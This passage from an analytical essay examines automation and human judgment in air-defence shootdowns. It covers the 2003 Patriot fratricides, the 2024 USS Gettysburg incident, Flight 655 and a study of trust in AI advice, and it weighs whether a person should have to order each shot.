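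Kahn and colleagues also reported that cadets rejected the AI's correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concluded that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The cadet figure is doubtful. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. The study counted 516, so it seems to have included nearly all of them, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Because the study defined following advice as switching to it, a cadet who was right the first time and kept that answer after the AI agreed may have been counted as rejecting good advice. That would have happened often, since the cadets got 77% of their practice pictures right.

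The comparison on wrong advice avoids this problem but has others. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets answered in 2025. It is also unclear whether the cadets' training caused the difference, as the study acknowledges.

The experiment has little bearing on Vincennes because Aegis gave the men in the CIC no advice about what the aircraft was. The closest parallel is that both the cadets and GW gave weight to a source's record. The cadets changed their minds nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, while whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. GW trusted men who had been reliable before but were wrong about this aircraft.

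### Patriot in 2003

The record of the Army's Patriot missile batteries in the invasion of Iraq is a better guide to what automatic firing does among friendly aircraft. The Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to CNAS (2017). Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in March and April 2003, killing three crew members.

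The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the batteries' performance and found that in one case a battery mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar, and in the other for a ballistic missile. The Patriots were assigned to stop missiles, not aircraft, in that war, and were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A rule limiting fire to missiles would have spared Flight 655, but the Patriot batteries were meant to fire only at missiles and still destroyed two fighters because the system misidentified them.

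The public evidence on the mode is incomplete. The Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and wrote that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, but its full report is classified and the published summary does not give the mode for either shot. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the shootdowns were "believed to be" in automatic. The British inquiry into the loss of its Tornado listed the battery's "autonomous operation" as a contributory factor, but in context this probably meant that the battery lacked a view of the wider battle, not that the computer fired by itself. Semi-automatic mode might not have saved either aircraft, because an operator trained to trust the software would probably have approved a shot at what appeared to be an incoming missile.

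The Board also blamed Mode IV, the encrypted allied code, which it said had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The air-defence systems, including Aegis, did not share their tracks in the way commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone".

The large number of friendly aircraft made all this worse. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that the Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, and none did any damage. The two mistaken shots amounted to about one in every 20,000 flights, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18% of the Patriot's engagements, or two out of eleven. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate system will aim many of its few shots at friendly aircraft.

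Oman's control center handled nearly 1,800 airliner flights in one week of July 1988, while the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship in the Gulf had been in February. An automatic rule that was wrong about one in every 20,000 of those flights would have shot at an airliner about every eleven weeks. This exaggerates the danger, because most of the flights passed nowhere near an Aegis ship.

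The Board concluded that Patriot operators needed more control over the system. It accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design, but said such a design was poorly suited to a war with so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft.

### Gettysburg in 2024

The Navy's investigators blamed the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg for the decision to shoot at two American fighters, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. This confirms that a person ordered the missiles fired, though the published accounts do not specify which Aegis mode the ship was using.

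Earlier that night, American aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Truman carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. The cruiser's identification equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, and the men on watch did not know it was down. Link 16, the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had also reduced the SPY-1 radar's coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before firing.

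People aboard Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, according to Marine Corps Times, but two Super Hornets were still returning to the carrier. The cruiser fired a missile at each. The first crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

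This case looks more like automation bias than anything aboard Vincennes. The crew in this case took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence, but the equipment that should have received one was faulty. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that this equipment and Link 16 were working. Kahn and colleagues would call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine has not prompted them. They noted that their experiment could not test for such errors.

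An automatic rule might have done no better than the crew. A jet coming in to land flies low and toward the ships, as a cruise missile does, so a rule based on height and course would have needed speed to tell them apart. A rule that relied on the identification equipment would have been affected by the same fault as the crew.

The power to call off an engagement did not help much either. A call of "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio circuit, but the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

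The Navy judged the two captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers acted prudently on the information people gave him. Investigators of the 2024 shootdown considered all the information available to the captain, including what he could have found out about his faulty equipment, and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose reported. The Navy relieved him about a month after the shootdown. Rogers would have been harder to clear by the 2024 standard, since the airliner's correct altitude was available on consoles a few feet away.

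### Should a person have to order the shot?

The main reason to require a human order against an aircraft at medium height is that the crew usually has minutes to decide. In that time a captain can wait, ask another ship, or notice something the author of a rule never considered. Once the captain has approved a rule, the only new information it can use is the data and labels that reach it. The figures from Iraq also support requiring a human order wherever friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy aircraft.

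However, people ordered the shots at Flight 655 and at the Super Hornets, and in both cases the crew had already wrongly concluded that the aircraft was a threat. Requiring an order does not prevent a mistaken shot if the captain hears only the crew's wrong conclusion. Most of the rules in the table would have spared the airliner, whatever the crew believed. A crew can also test a rule against local traffic beforehand, but it cannot test a tired captain's judgment that way.

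Testing against a week of Gulf traffic would have exposed the flaw in the label-based rule, which would have matched airliners from Bandar Abbas every day. But it would probably have missed an error that occurred once in 20,000 flights, because fewer than 2,000 flights passed in a week. The argument for automatic fire is much stronger against a sea-skimming missile, because it leaves little time to respond and almost nothing harmless resembles it.

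The Navy could also have Aegis check an order to fire on an aircraft before releasing the missile, comparing the crew's reasons with its own data and making the captain confirm the shot if they disagreed. On 3 July it could have shown Rogers that the aircraft he thought was descending was climbing, and that no Mode II reply belonged to its track. He would have needed a few seconds to read this, and the launch took 17 seconds anyway. Rogers might still have confirmed the shot if Crowe was right that the altitude report did not determine the decision to fire. The same check would have done little to protect the Super Hornets if the ship's own identification data were wrong.
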